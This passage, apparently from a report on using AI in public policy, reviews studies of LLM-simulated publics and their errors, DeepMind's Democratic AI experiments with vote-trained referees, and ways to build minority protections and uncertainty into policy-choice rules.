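People's willingness to act also depends on what they believe about one another, as with the landlords who misjudged other landlords. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested whether models can predict such beliefs. They used a survey in which almost 130,000 people in 125 countries said whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change and estimated how many of their compatriots would. In the average country, these estimates were about 29 percentage points too low.

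Four models estimated what people in each country believed. The best, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by about 5 points on average, which is small compared with the 29-point gap. But the researchers had given it detailed information, including the true share of willing people in each country. With only the country's name, its error was 7.6 points. Ordinary regression, a standard statistical method, did about as well as the model with full information when fitted to the same kind of data.

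The choice of model mattered more than the method. Llama 4 Maverick was off by 7 points, GPT-4o mini by 13 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 15. All four models are small or old, so the ranking is a poor guide to current models. But a city that had asked only one of them could not have told from the answer whether it was off by 5 points or 15. The errors were also larger in poorer countries and where fewer people use the internet.

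### Twins on unfamiliar questions

The digital-twin company simile.ai, which is based on Park and colleagues' research, has raised $100 million, according to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Peng and colleagues built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. The 164 measured outcomes included attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

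The first column of results below shows how close the answers were, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the largest possible miss. The second column shows how well each method distinguished people who gave higher answers from those who gave lower ones.

| What the model received | Closeness | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
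| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of answers about a person therefore made almost no difference to closeness. Peng and colleagues identify five distortions that could explain this:

- Insufficient individuation: twins resemble the model's generic answers more than they resemble their own person.
- Stereotyping: twins answer as their demographic group would.
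- Representation bias: twins are more accurate for some groups than for others, for example by education or income.
- Ideological bias: twins' answers are skewed politically.
- Hyper-rationality: twins act more like calculating, self-interested people than real people do.

Some of this may have improved since. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both surveys and interviews, its answers were closer to the real person's than to the generic or stereotyped answer and had almost no political lean, but they were still hyper-rational. The type of question also seems to matter. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins from a German household survey that has run for 41 years, and their best correlation was 0.59. But their test questions came from the same survey as the twins' data, and inferring one fact about a household from others is easier than predicting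 an opinion on something new. Predicting reactions to a new city plan is more like Peng and colleagues' test.

People's inconsistency explains only part of the twins' failure. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how far each person's answers differ from the average answer to the same question. In a dataset where people answered twice, about 61% of the variance in those differences was stable, and the model captured roughly a tenth of the stable part that was specific to the question. It predicted support for particular policies much better than answers on other subjects, which is encouraging for this use. Still, in all four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model. That comparison favours the average because it comes from real answers to the question, and a city that already had those answers would not need a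 simulation.

Errors in predicting individuals often don't cancel out, so they matter even to a district that doesn't need to know which parents will object. In studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their mean). They calculated that a poll of ten people would have roughly the same error.

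### Lost variance

Protesters come from the unhappy end of the range of opinion, so a forecast of backlash needs the spread of opinion as well as its average. When language models simulate a population, their answers tend to vary less than real people's. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) compares the choices that adults in Chile, France and Brazil made between pairs of policy proposals with the choices models made when simulating those people. A statistical method placed the real and simulated people on a two-dimensional map, with those who chose alike close together. The variance (squared standard deviation) of the simulated people's positions was only 0.4% to 10.5% of the real people's.

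The models' choices also depended on the order of the two proposals, which should not matter. Swapping the order changed between 12% and 31% of the choices. On one set of Chilean choices, the models matched the real person's choice 53% to 61% of the time, while a simple rule of picking the generally more popular proposal matched it 68% of the time.

A forecast that loses variance can miss a protest even if it gets the mean right. Suppose a city of 50,000 adults has a mean approval of 0.5 for a plan, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and anyone below −1.5 protests. That cutoff is two standard deviations below the mean, so about 2.3% of adults, or 1,140 people, protest. If a simulated public has the same mean but a tenth of the variance, its standard deviation is √0.1, or about 0.32. The cutoff is then more than six standard deviations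 below the mean, so the forecast is zero protesters.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest commercial models may lose less of the variation in people's answers. Park and colleagues found that the standard deviation of Claude Opus 5.5's answers was 70% of the human figure when the model had only demographic facts, and 87% when it had surveys and interviews. The table applies those percentages to the same city.

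| Standard deviation of simulated approval | Forecast share protesting | Forecast protesters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (same as people) | 2.3% | 1,140 |
| 0.87 | 1.1% | 540 |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 110 |
| 0.32 (a tenth of the variance) | 0% | 0 |

Even the best of these simulated publics would miss more than half the protesters. An error in the mean can distort the forecast just as much. If the spread is right but the mean is off by 0.35, as in Peng and colleagues' studies, the forecast is about 470 or about 2,500 protesters, depending on the direction of the error.

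A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three models on American political surveys. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the only closed commercial model, produced the most distorted results. Within each party, the standard deviation of its personas' answers was 41% of the human figure, and party membership explained more than seven times as much of the variance as it does among real people. If a plan divides the parties, a simulation like this could also raise false alarms by greatly overstating one party's opposition. Bang and colleagues tested this model on only one survey and gave it little time to reason.

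Making the model's answers more random widens their spread, but the same persona then gives different answers when asked twice, whereas real people mostly repeat themselves. Bang and colleagues instead give each persona a stable level of interest in politics, a set of values and some disagreements with its party. Personas that follow politics less closely get more disagreements, because research on public opinion suggests that such people form their views issue by issue. This makes the simulated public more realistic without making its answers erratic, though the gains with GPT-6.1-Sol were partial.

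Another option is to skip personas and ask the model directly what percentage of a group would give each answer. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested this on GPT-4o mini and compared it with asking the model 20 times to answer as one member of the group. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases and cost less. Its standard deviation was on average 0.04 above the human figure, compared with 0.42 below for the personas. The test covered 84 questions on American politics, where polls are plentiful and many are probably in the model's training data. For a local plan that nobody has polled, the model has much less relevant data.

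### Which emotion, and what happens next

Opposition can take different forms depending on what people feel. In *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict emotional reactions to pointless official procedures. In an earlier experiment, people in Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China went through such a procedure while software analysed their facial expressions. Germans mainly showed anger, frustration and confusion, while people in mainland China mainly showed fear, surprise and anger. People in Hong Kong hardly reacted.

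GPT-5's top three emotions matched those in the German experiment when its prompt described the culture and the person. For mainland China, it typically got one of the three right. Describing the culture didn't reliably help, and it made Gemini 3 Pro's answers for mainland China worse. None of the four models put fear in the top three for mainland China. That omission could matter in practice, because frightened citizens may comply without complaining, and officials could mistake their silence for consent.

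This pilot study used a single scenario, set in a university. The face-reading software may also be less accurate for some cultures than for others, so part of the mismatch may come from errors in the human data.

People's reactions also change as they learn more. Officials often expect opposition to soften once they have explained a plan, and they might use a simulated public to test this cheaply. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared personas from five models with 526 American voters who had received balanced briefings on five policy areas in 2019. After the briefings, the voters were slightly less hostile to the other party, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but none of the models matched them.

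| | Change in hostility to the other party |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

A city that relied on Claude or Llama would overestimate what an information campaign can do, and one that relied on GPT-5.1 might cancel a useful campaign. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the voters had also met to discuss the issues, whereas the personas only read the briefing. That could explain a difference in how much opinions changed, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. They didn't when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles about subjects such as pasta and chess.

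### Why small differences decide whether a protest grows

People look at what others are doing when they decide how to act, but the example of the 50,000 adults assumed that each person decides alone. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this influence in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already have joined before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 joins once 50 others are rioting.

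Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot would end with one rioter because nobody would be willing to be second.

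No survey or simulation could detect that difference. The two crowds hold practically the same opinions, so a forecast based on those opinions would be the same for both, even though one crowd riots and in the other only one person makes trouble.

A forecaster who knew exactly how thresholds were distributed in a city could still give only probabilities for how a particular crowd would react. Suppose every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a large city, and 100 residents happen to gather in a square. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them has a threshold of 0, in which case nothing happens. The chance that all 100 end up rioting is only about 2.7%.

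Lost variance is especially harmful here because it removes the people who would riot first. In Park and colleagues' best-informed Claude personas, the standard deviation was 87% of the true figure. If a simulation pulled the 100 thresholds towards their average by the same proportion, the lowest would rise from 0 to about 6. Nobody would start the riot, so the forecast would fall from 100 rioters to none.

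Real protests are less fragile than the one in this example. People care more about what friends and neighbours do than about a head count, and several people may be willing to start. Boston's parents also learned their new school times on the same day, and could see from an online petition how many others were angry. Even so, a forecast of backlash should give a range of outcomes with probabilities, because a single number for expected turnout is likely to mislead. The forecaster also needs to ask what people believe about others' opposition, since someone who thinks she is alone may stay silent until she sees a petition with other people's signatures. Once the plan is public, the number of signatures in the first few days is probably better evidence than any earlier simulation.

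Letting personas talk to each other adds people's influence on one another to the simulation, but the personas may agree too readily. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which networks of language models drifted towards consensus. If simulated neighbours agree more readily than real ones, the simulation will show general calm or general revolt too often.

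### Tests against real reactions

The most useful test would compare a forecast from a simulated public with what people did after a real decision. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) come close in *Augur*, which tests a system developed at the payments company PayPal on 50 past product and policy changes with known outcomes. The system, also called Augur, reads the documents describing a change, creates personas of the people affected and has them post and reply to each other for several rounds. It then recommends releasing the change, revising it, delaying it, limiting it to some groups or adding measures to soften its effects.

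For 16 of these changes, Khedar and colleagues found a record of what the public had said at the time. Four language models judged what share of the public's real concerns had come up in the simulation, and their estimates ranged from 67% to 90%. This is the best evidence that decision-makers can use a simulated public to learn of specific objections, such as a parent's childcare problem. However, the percentages don't account for false alarms, so a simulation that raised every conceivable objection would score 100%. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how many of the simulated concerns were wrong.

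The simulation was much less informative about whether people would be for or against a change. It got the direction right in 11 or 12 of the 16 cases, depending on the judge. Since people had actually opposed 11 of the changes, always predicting opposition would have been right about as often.

The system's recommendations were poor when it ran all its stages, matching what had actually happened in 14% to 40% of the 50 cases, where guessing would get 20%. It recommended softening measures in 62% to 80% of cases, although that was the right answer in only 20%. A decision-maker who followed it would have weakened many changes that the public was ready to accept. The simulated reactions may not have caused these errors. When the researchers gave them directly to four models, accuracy rose by 5.5 points on average, just short of the 6-point threshold for success they had set in advance.

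The models may also have memorized the cases during training. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the right outcome 84% of the time from the title of the decision alone. Perhaps the titles made the outcomes easy to guess, but the model may also have seen them in its training data. The researchers also used the model to help label the outcomes, which they disclose as a possible source of bias.

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, compared the movements of a simulated public with those of real people under the United Arab Emirates' pandemic rules. They created ten personas, told them the date and how strict the rules were, and asked how likely each was to go to work, shop or stay at home. They then adjusted the answers to fit a year of Google data on where people had been, and tested the result on a later period.

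Across six types of place, the simulation's average error was 21% lower than a standard statistical method's. But the simulation was more accurate for only three of the six, and without workplaces, where the statistical method failed badly, its average error would have been about 18% higher than the statistical method's. The study also measured where people went, not what they felt. Residents who stayed at home under a lockdown may have supported it, resented it or feared a fine.

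Neither study shows that a simulated public can forecast the size of a backlash against an enacted policy. Such forecasts are difficult to test because, as *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) points out, nobody observes the reaction to plans that a government did not adopt. If a simulation had warned Boston about its timetable and the district had dropped the plan, the city would never have found out whether the warning was right. Many researchers don't test their simulations against data at all. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg in which 15 of 35 studies of simulated people relied only on subjective judgements of whether the results seemed right.

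A forecaster can at least record a prediction for the plan that goes ahead. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, has done this for the planned closure of a section of metro line, which buses will replace for several months. His model learned from published survey results for population groups in about 40 European countries. It adjusts a conventional estimate based on how much longer each journey will take, raising the predicted share of affected passengers who will drive, travel less or travel at other times from 9.3% to 11.8%. It also predicts that people under 40 will change their habits more than older passengers. Without the conventional estimate, the model's figure was 45% and depended little on the length of the delay.

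Imam founded the company that sells the system, so he has an interest in a good result. But he has published a digital fingerprint of the forecast and of the rule for scoring it, which will reveal any later change to either. The forecast covers how passengers will travel but not how angry they will be. A city could use the same procedure to forecast complaints or petition signatures, which it can count.

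## Training an AI on how people respond to its policies

A policymaker can use simulated people to find a policy as well as to test one. A program can try thousands of policies on them and keep adjusting the policy to win more approval. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested this approach at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and then let real people vote on the result (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

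### The investment game

Four strangers play online for real money. In every round, one player receives an endowment of 10 coins, and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a "referee" shares it out according to a rule.

Koster and colleagues used three standard rules for comparison. They took the names in brackets from political philosophy.

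- Everyone gets an equal share (strict egalitarian).
- Each player's share is proportional to the coins they contributed (libertarian).
- Each player's share is proportional to the fraction of their endowment they contributed (liberal egalitarian).

Suppose four players have endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. The richest player contributes 5 coins and the others contribute both of theirs, so the fund is 11 × 1.6 = 17.6 coins. Equal shares are 4.4 coins each. If shares are proportional to the number of coins contributed, the richest player gets 8 and the others get 3.2 each. If shares are proportional to the fraction of endowment contributed, the richest player counts as 0.5 and the others as 1 each. The richest player then gets 0.5/3.5 of the fund, about 2.5 coins, and the others get about 5.0 each.

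| Rule | Richest player gets back | Each other player gets back | Richest player's total | Richest player's total after contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| By contribution | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| By fraction of endowment | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

The poorer players do best under the fraction rule, but the richest player would earn more by keeping all 10 coins, which would leave each of the others with only 3.2. A referee who wants votes therefore has to be generous to the three poorer players without discouraging the richest from contributing. Real players behaved much as the table suggests. Under the fraction rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute more but the richest player did not, and he contributed less when the others were poorer.

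### The training loop

The researchers first recorded people playing under various rules. They trained neural networks on 4,809 ten-round games to predict how many coins a player would contribute next, given everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts so far. These networks then replaced the human players.

The simulated players also had to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to their endowment, so the researchers used this formula:

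P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

P(A) is the probability that a player votes for rule A over rule B. R_A is the player's payout divided by their endowment, added up over ten rounds of rule A, and R_B is the same sum for rule B. Suppose the players repeat the round above ten times with equal shares (A) and ten times with shares by contribution (B). Each poorer player has an R of 22 under equal shares and 16 under shares by contribution, and almost certainly votes for equal shares. The richest player has an R of 4.4 under equal shares and 8 under shares by contribution, so the chance that he votes for equal shares is below 1%. Equal shares win by three votes to one, as long as nobody changes their contribution.

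The AI referee was another neural network, which took in each round's endowments and contributions and set each player's share of the fund. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train it to win as many simulated votes as possible against the fraction rule, which had beaten the other standard rules and mixtures of them in a simulated tournament. They then tested the AI's rule on new people, used the new data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

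The final rule pays players roughly according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It therefore compensates players who start with little and penalises those who free-ride. The researchers had given the network no memory of earlier rounds, which allowed them to describe the rule in these simple terms.

### How people voted

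In the main experiment, 2,508 new people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a standard rule, then voted on which to play again for more money. They had to learn from experience how each rule worked. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against shares by contribution and 54.5% against the fraction rule. The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), breaks the votes down by endowment. The last column shows a separate experiment with a rule trained on self-interested simulated players.

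| Endowments | Against equal shares | Against shares by contribution | Against the fraction rule | Against the rule trained on self-interested players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.1% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.6% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

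The AI's advantage disappeared when inequality was greatest. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, its rule got only 43.5% of 372 votes against the fraction rule, so players probably preferred the fraction rule. The simulation had predicted a narrow win for the AI's rule, with 51.3%. Koster and colleagues conclude that the two rules were equally good under high inequality, but they combine the two most unequal conditions, where the AI's rule got 47.4% overall.

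When endowments are equal, sharing by contribution and sharing by fraction of endowment contributed are the same rule. The AI's rule got 59.9% against the first and 64.5% against the second, so chance alone can apparently shift these percentages by several points.

The researchers also compared the AI with human referees. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. When the players' endowments were 10, 4, 4 and 4, the AI's rule won 63.3% of the votes according to the preprint and 62.4% according to the published paper. The human referees were less willing to give the richest player a low payout, and they gave the poorer players too little credit for generous contributions. The referees were amateurs who had each practised on three full games, whereas the AI had trained on about five million.

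The players did not know which referee was human, and the researchers slowed the AI's decisions to a human pace. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people might have preferred the human referee if they had known which one it was. But Chugunova and Luhan (2022) found in *Ruled by robots* that over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm for decisions about redistribution.

### The rule trained on self-interested players

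Recording thousands of games is slow and expensive. If people try to earn as much as they can, a designer could instead train the referee on simulated players who do the same. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second referee on players they called "rational".

Each of these players knows the referee's rule exactly and starts with a random level of generosity. After every round, the player works out whether contributing slightly more or slightly less would have earned more, assuming the others don't change, and moves in that direction. The researchers kept everything else the same, including the voting formula they had derived from people, so the two referees' training differed only in how the players contributed.

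A new group of 736 people tried both rules, and 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations of people. When endowments were unequal, the other rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who were a majority of the four voters. But the richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less, including the poorer players.

The earlier example shows how this can happen. If the richest player contributes 5 coins and gets nothing back, the other three share 17.6 coins and receive about 5.9 each, more than under any of the standard rules. Once he stops contributing, they share 9.6 coins and receive 3.2 each, so the rule favours the poorer players only while he contributes.

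Training may have failed to reveal this problem partly because the simulated players consider only small changes to their contributions as they learn. Suppose a player has 10 coins and gets 6 back if he contributes them all. If he contributed 9, he would get 4.5 back and end up with 5.5, so he stays at 10, although he could keep all 10 by contributing nothing. A person would probably notice that he puts in 10 coins and gets back 6. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows the weakness of one simple model of self-interest, and a model whose players considered larger changes might have done better.

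The human-trained rule's advantage also depended on how unequally the players started. It got about 66% of the votes when the poorer players had 6 or 8 coins, but only 53% when they had 2 or 4, a margin that could be due to chance. This is surprising, because losing the richest player's contributions should hurt most when he has most of the money. Perhaps he contributed little under either rule in those groups. When all four players started with 10 coins, the two rules behaved almost identically, and the human-trained one got 47.9%. Koster and colleagues conclude that self-interest may describe people well when they start as equals.

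The human data helped the AI predict when people would stop cooperating, but it did not give the AI a concept of fairness. The voting formula contains only a player's own payout and endowment, and it predicted votes less well when the researchers added inequality or other players' payouts. By far the strongest predictor of players' votes was which referee they said would make them personally better off. Inequality aversion, which helps explain refusals in the ultimatum game, seems to have mattered less here.

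*The Good Shepherd* (2022), by the same researchers, suggests that human data isn't always necessary. They trained a referee for a similar game entirely on simulated players who learn as they play. When 236 groups of people played the game, the referee did about as well as it had in simulation. However, it was trained to increase contributions, which a rule can do without being popular.

*The AI Economist*, by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, used self-interested simulated citizens to design a tax system that would maximize the product of total income and equality. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting tax rates were above 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes, and that voters would be unlikely to accept them. The simulated citizens could respond to a tax by working less, but they could not protest or vote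 against it.

### Later experiments

The closest thing to a replication is *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), from the same team. It used the same game but began with a random rule. Each group played two games under one rule and voted for the game they preferred. The games turned out differently because people behave differently each time, so the votes showed which outcomes people liked. The AI used the votes to improve the rule, and the researchers tested the new version on new people.

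After seven cycles, the new rule resembled the earlier one, although the AI had needed only about a quarter as many games. The new rule got 54.3% of the votes against the fraction rule, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The experiment also showed that models of people go out of date when the policy changes. Networks trained on early groups became steadily worse at predicting later groups, who played under a different rule. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of the method, because designers need a good model of people to find a good policy, but people have to experience the policy before anyone can build that model. A district that trained a simulated public on reactions to an old timetable would have the same problem predicting reactions to a new one.

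An AI can also learn a policy that makes people better off but is less popular with them than a simpler one. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a game in which a planner distributes units from a common pool to four players over 40 rounds. The players keep some of what they receive and return the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool can hold 200 units and stays full if everyone returns about 71%. The researchers trained the planner to maximise the players' total earnings instead of their votes.

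When the planner gave everyone an equal share, only 5% of games reached the final round with all four players still receiving units. When it gave units in proportion to what players had last returned, 60% of games reached the end, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing never received units again. With the AI planner, 65% of games reached the end, just over half of them with all four players, and total earnings were about 150% higher than with proportional shares. When players returned nothing, the AI typically shut them out for one to five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer.

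The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates the AI's habit of sharing more equally when the pool is full:

offer = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × s, where w = (R/200)²²

R is the number of units in the pool, and s is the player's share of everything returned in the previous round. When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units, w is about 0.32. At 180 it is about 0.10, so offers depend almost entirely on what players returned.

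Players earned more under a retrained version of the AI than under this simple rule, but they clearly preferred the rule. They rated it as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. The rule also produced more equal earnings. However, the researchers had explained to players how the rule worked but had described only the AI's aim, so players may have preferred the rule because of the explanation, the greater equality or both.

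An AI can also influence who deals with whom. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner to recommend making or breaking connections between members of a group. By the end of the game, 77.7% of players' choices were cooperative, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections never changed. The planner took a more conciliatory approach to uncooperative players than earlier strategies, which had separated them from the rest.

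Even without an AI, people can find a rule that rewards contributors. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 76 groups of five, most of which voted in every round on who should get the money from a shared fund. When voting was free, most people voted to reward those who had contributed at least the average. Contributions averaged 6.99 units out of 10, compared with 3.88 in groups that always split the fund equally. When a vote cost 3 units, abstentions rose from 2.4% to 40% and contributions fell to 5.12. The Democratic AI players voted at no cost, so we can learn little from their experiment about policies on which only the most motivated people express a view.

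Some recent studies have returned to simulated agents. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains a planner to infer agents' hidden traits and maximise their total returns. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies how a planner can sustain cooperation among neighbours who share resources. Simulations are cheaper than experiments on people, but the comparison with the "rational" referee shows how a policy that works on simulated agents can fail on real people.

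### From the game to real policy

The Democratic AI players could earn at most £8 in a session of 20 to 30 minutes, and they received their endowments at random, so nobody had earned a privileged position or built a life around it. The equal split could have acted as a status quo, because players began with ten rounds of it and their screens presented the referee's decisions as changes to it. The researchers checked this by adding a round of games with shares based on contribution before the test, and the AI's rule still won. But a status quo that has lasted ten minutes is a weak substitute for the school start times that Boston's families had lived with for 27 years.

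The players also tried both rules before they voted. Boston's parents had to judge the new timetable from an announcement, and many might have felt differently after a term. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently to a description of a rule than to experiencing it.

Letting people try a policy first is also the hardest part of the method to transfer, because training requires people to live under unfinished policies. A school district can't try seven timetables on its families. Balaguer and colleagues say their method is suitable only where such experiments are safe, and suggest ruling out harmful policies beforehand and starting with simulated data. The common-pool study proposes applications such as auctions and amusement park queues, where a bad rule would do limited harm.

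People who care about a real policy may also try to influence the training. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know an AI is learning from their behaviour could act strategically to shift the result. They add that networks trained to imitate people can't predict a sudden change in how a whole group behaves. A protest that spreads because people see others joining is one such change.

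Training an AI to win a majority also gives it little reason to limit the harm to people whose votes it has already lost. Under the voting formula, a player whose R is 3 points lower under the AI's rule than under the rival rule has a 1.5% chance of voting for the AI's rule. If the AI makes that player ten times worse off, it loses at most another 0.015 of a vote. The richest player in the game has some protection, because the others need his contributions. A few families who depend on an expensive bus route have nothing comparable to withhold, so an AI trained to win votes could cut the route to give everyone else a slightly better timetable.

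Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They argue that the danger is smaller in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as they do in real income distributions. They also suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective function, much as laws protect them in a democracy, but they didn't test this in their experiments.

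In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling the method democratic. They describe it as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also needs leadership, organised groups and public debate. People may change their minds when they discuss a policy, but a system that adds up their existing preferences doesn't give them that chance. The players in these experiments voted without any such debate.

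Koster and colleagues had already written that they don't support "AI government" and see the method as a way to discover policies that elected representatives can then accept or reject. This addresses the worry about who makes the final decision, but not the objection about debate. In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original experiments, conceded that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, and hoped that language models might help people deliberate. They described research on such systems as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and not ready for real-world use, especially for decisions about wealth or public health.

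## Writing social considerations into a decision rule

A designer who can forecast how a plan will affect each group can write protection for minorities into the decision rule instead of training an AI to win votes. Suppose a city is choosing between three bus plans and has forecast how each would change people's welfare, where 0 means no change and a negative number means that people end up worse off and resent it. Plan A cuts the expensive routes that a fifth of residents depend on, plan B reduces service on them, and plan C leaves them unchanged.

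| Plan | Savings ($ million) | Change for 80% of residents | Change for the other 20% | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +2 | −6 | 0.4 |
| B | 8 | +1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 | +1 | 0 | 0.8 |

If the objective function contains only savings, the optimiser picks A.

### Weights, limits and the worst-off

The most direct way to use the forecast is to add it to the objective function:

score = savings + w × average change in welfare

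The weight *w* is the amount, in millions of dollars, that the city would give up to raise average welfare by one point.

| w | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 11 | 8 | A |
| 15 | 16 | 17 | 16 | B |
| 25 | 20 | 23 | 24 | C |

A wins whenever *w* is below 10, B wins between 10 and 20, and C wins above 20.

With a weight, a large enough gain for some people can always outweigh a loss to others. When *w* is 5, the optimiser counts the minority's loss of 6 points and still picks A. If the city considers such a loss unacceptable however much the plan saves, it can use a constraint, such as "no group may lose more than 1 point". That rules out A, and the optimiser picks B because it saves more than C. But a constraint has no effect on losses within the limit. A plan that saved $8.1 million, did nothing for the majority and left the minority 1 point worse off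 would beat B.

The city could also judge each plan by the group that fares worst under it, a rule often associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The worst results are −6, −1 and 0, so C wins. This rule can be extreme, since it would still choose C over a plan that saved $100 million and gave the majority 5 points but left the minority a tenth of a point worse off. As a compromise, the city could give the minority's changes extra weight in the average. If they count three times, A wins only when *w* is below about 0.9, and C wins above about 6.7.

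All these rules depend on how the city divides people into groups. The minority's average loss of 1 point under plan B could come from half of them losing 3 points and the other half gaining 1. If the city treated the two halves as separate groups, B would break the limit.

The city may also be unsure of its own priorities, so the system can ask before it chooses. Suppose the system estimates that *w* is equally likely to be 5 or 25. Without asking, its best choice is B, which scores 11 or 23, an average of 17. If it asks first, it can pick A when the answer is 5 and C when the answer is 25, for an average of 18. Asking is therefore worth $1 million, and the system should do it unless it costs more than that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note more generally that human input may be valuable to an agent that is still estimating its objective.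 But if the system treats *w* as certain to be 15, it will calculate no benefit from asking, even if 15 is wrong.

Somebody has to choose *w*, and the choice can decide the outcome. An official who wants plan A only has to argue for a *w* of 9. But people don't need to agree on an exact number, since a councillor who favours 12 and one who favours 18 can both support B. Constraints involve the same kind of judgement, though less visibly, because a limit of half a point would pick C and a limit of 6 points would pick A. In Boston, policymakers set the weights on the city's official aims, but disruption seems to have had little or no weight.

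### Why optimisers choose plans whose harm was underestimated

Now suppose the forecast is wrong and puts the minority's loss under plan A at 1 point instead of 6. A's average change rises to 1.4, the highest of the three. Since A also saves the most, it scores highest at every weight, and it stays within the 1-point limit. The rule that judges plans by the worst-off group still picks C, but it would also fail if the forecast showed the minority gaining slightly from A.

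Overestimating the harm would do less damage. If the forecast put the loss at 11 points, the limit would correctly rule out A. The city can choose A only when the forecast underestimates its harm by at least 5 points. Picking the plan that looks best therefore favours plans whose harm the forecast underestimates, even if overestimates are just as common.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the problem its name. In one of its examples, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The option that looks best has an estimated value of 0.85 on average. With ten options the figure is about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5. A program that compares thousands of timetables has many chances to pick one whose value it has overestimated, although similar timetables tend to share their errors, which limits the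 effect.

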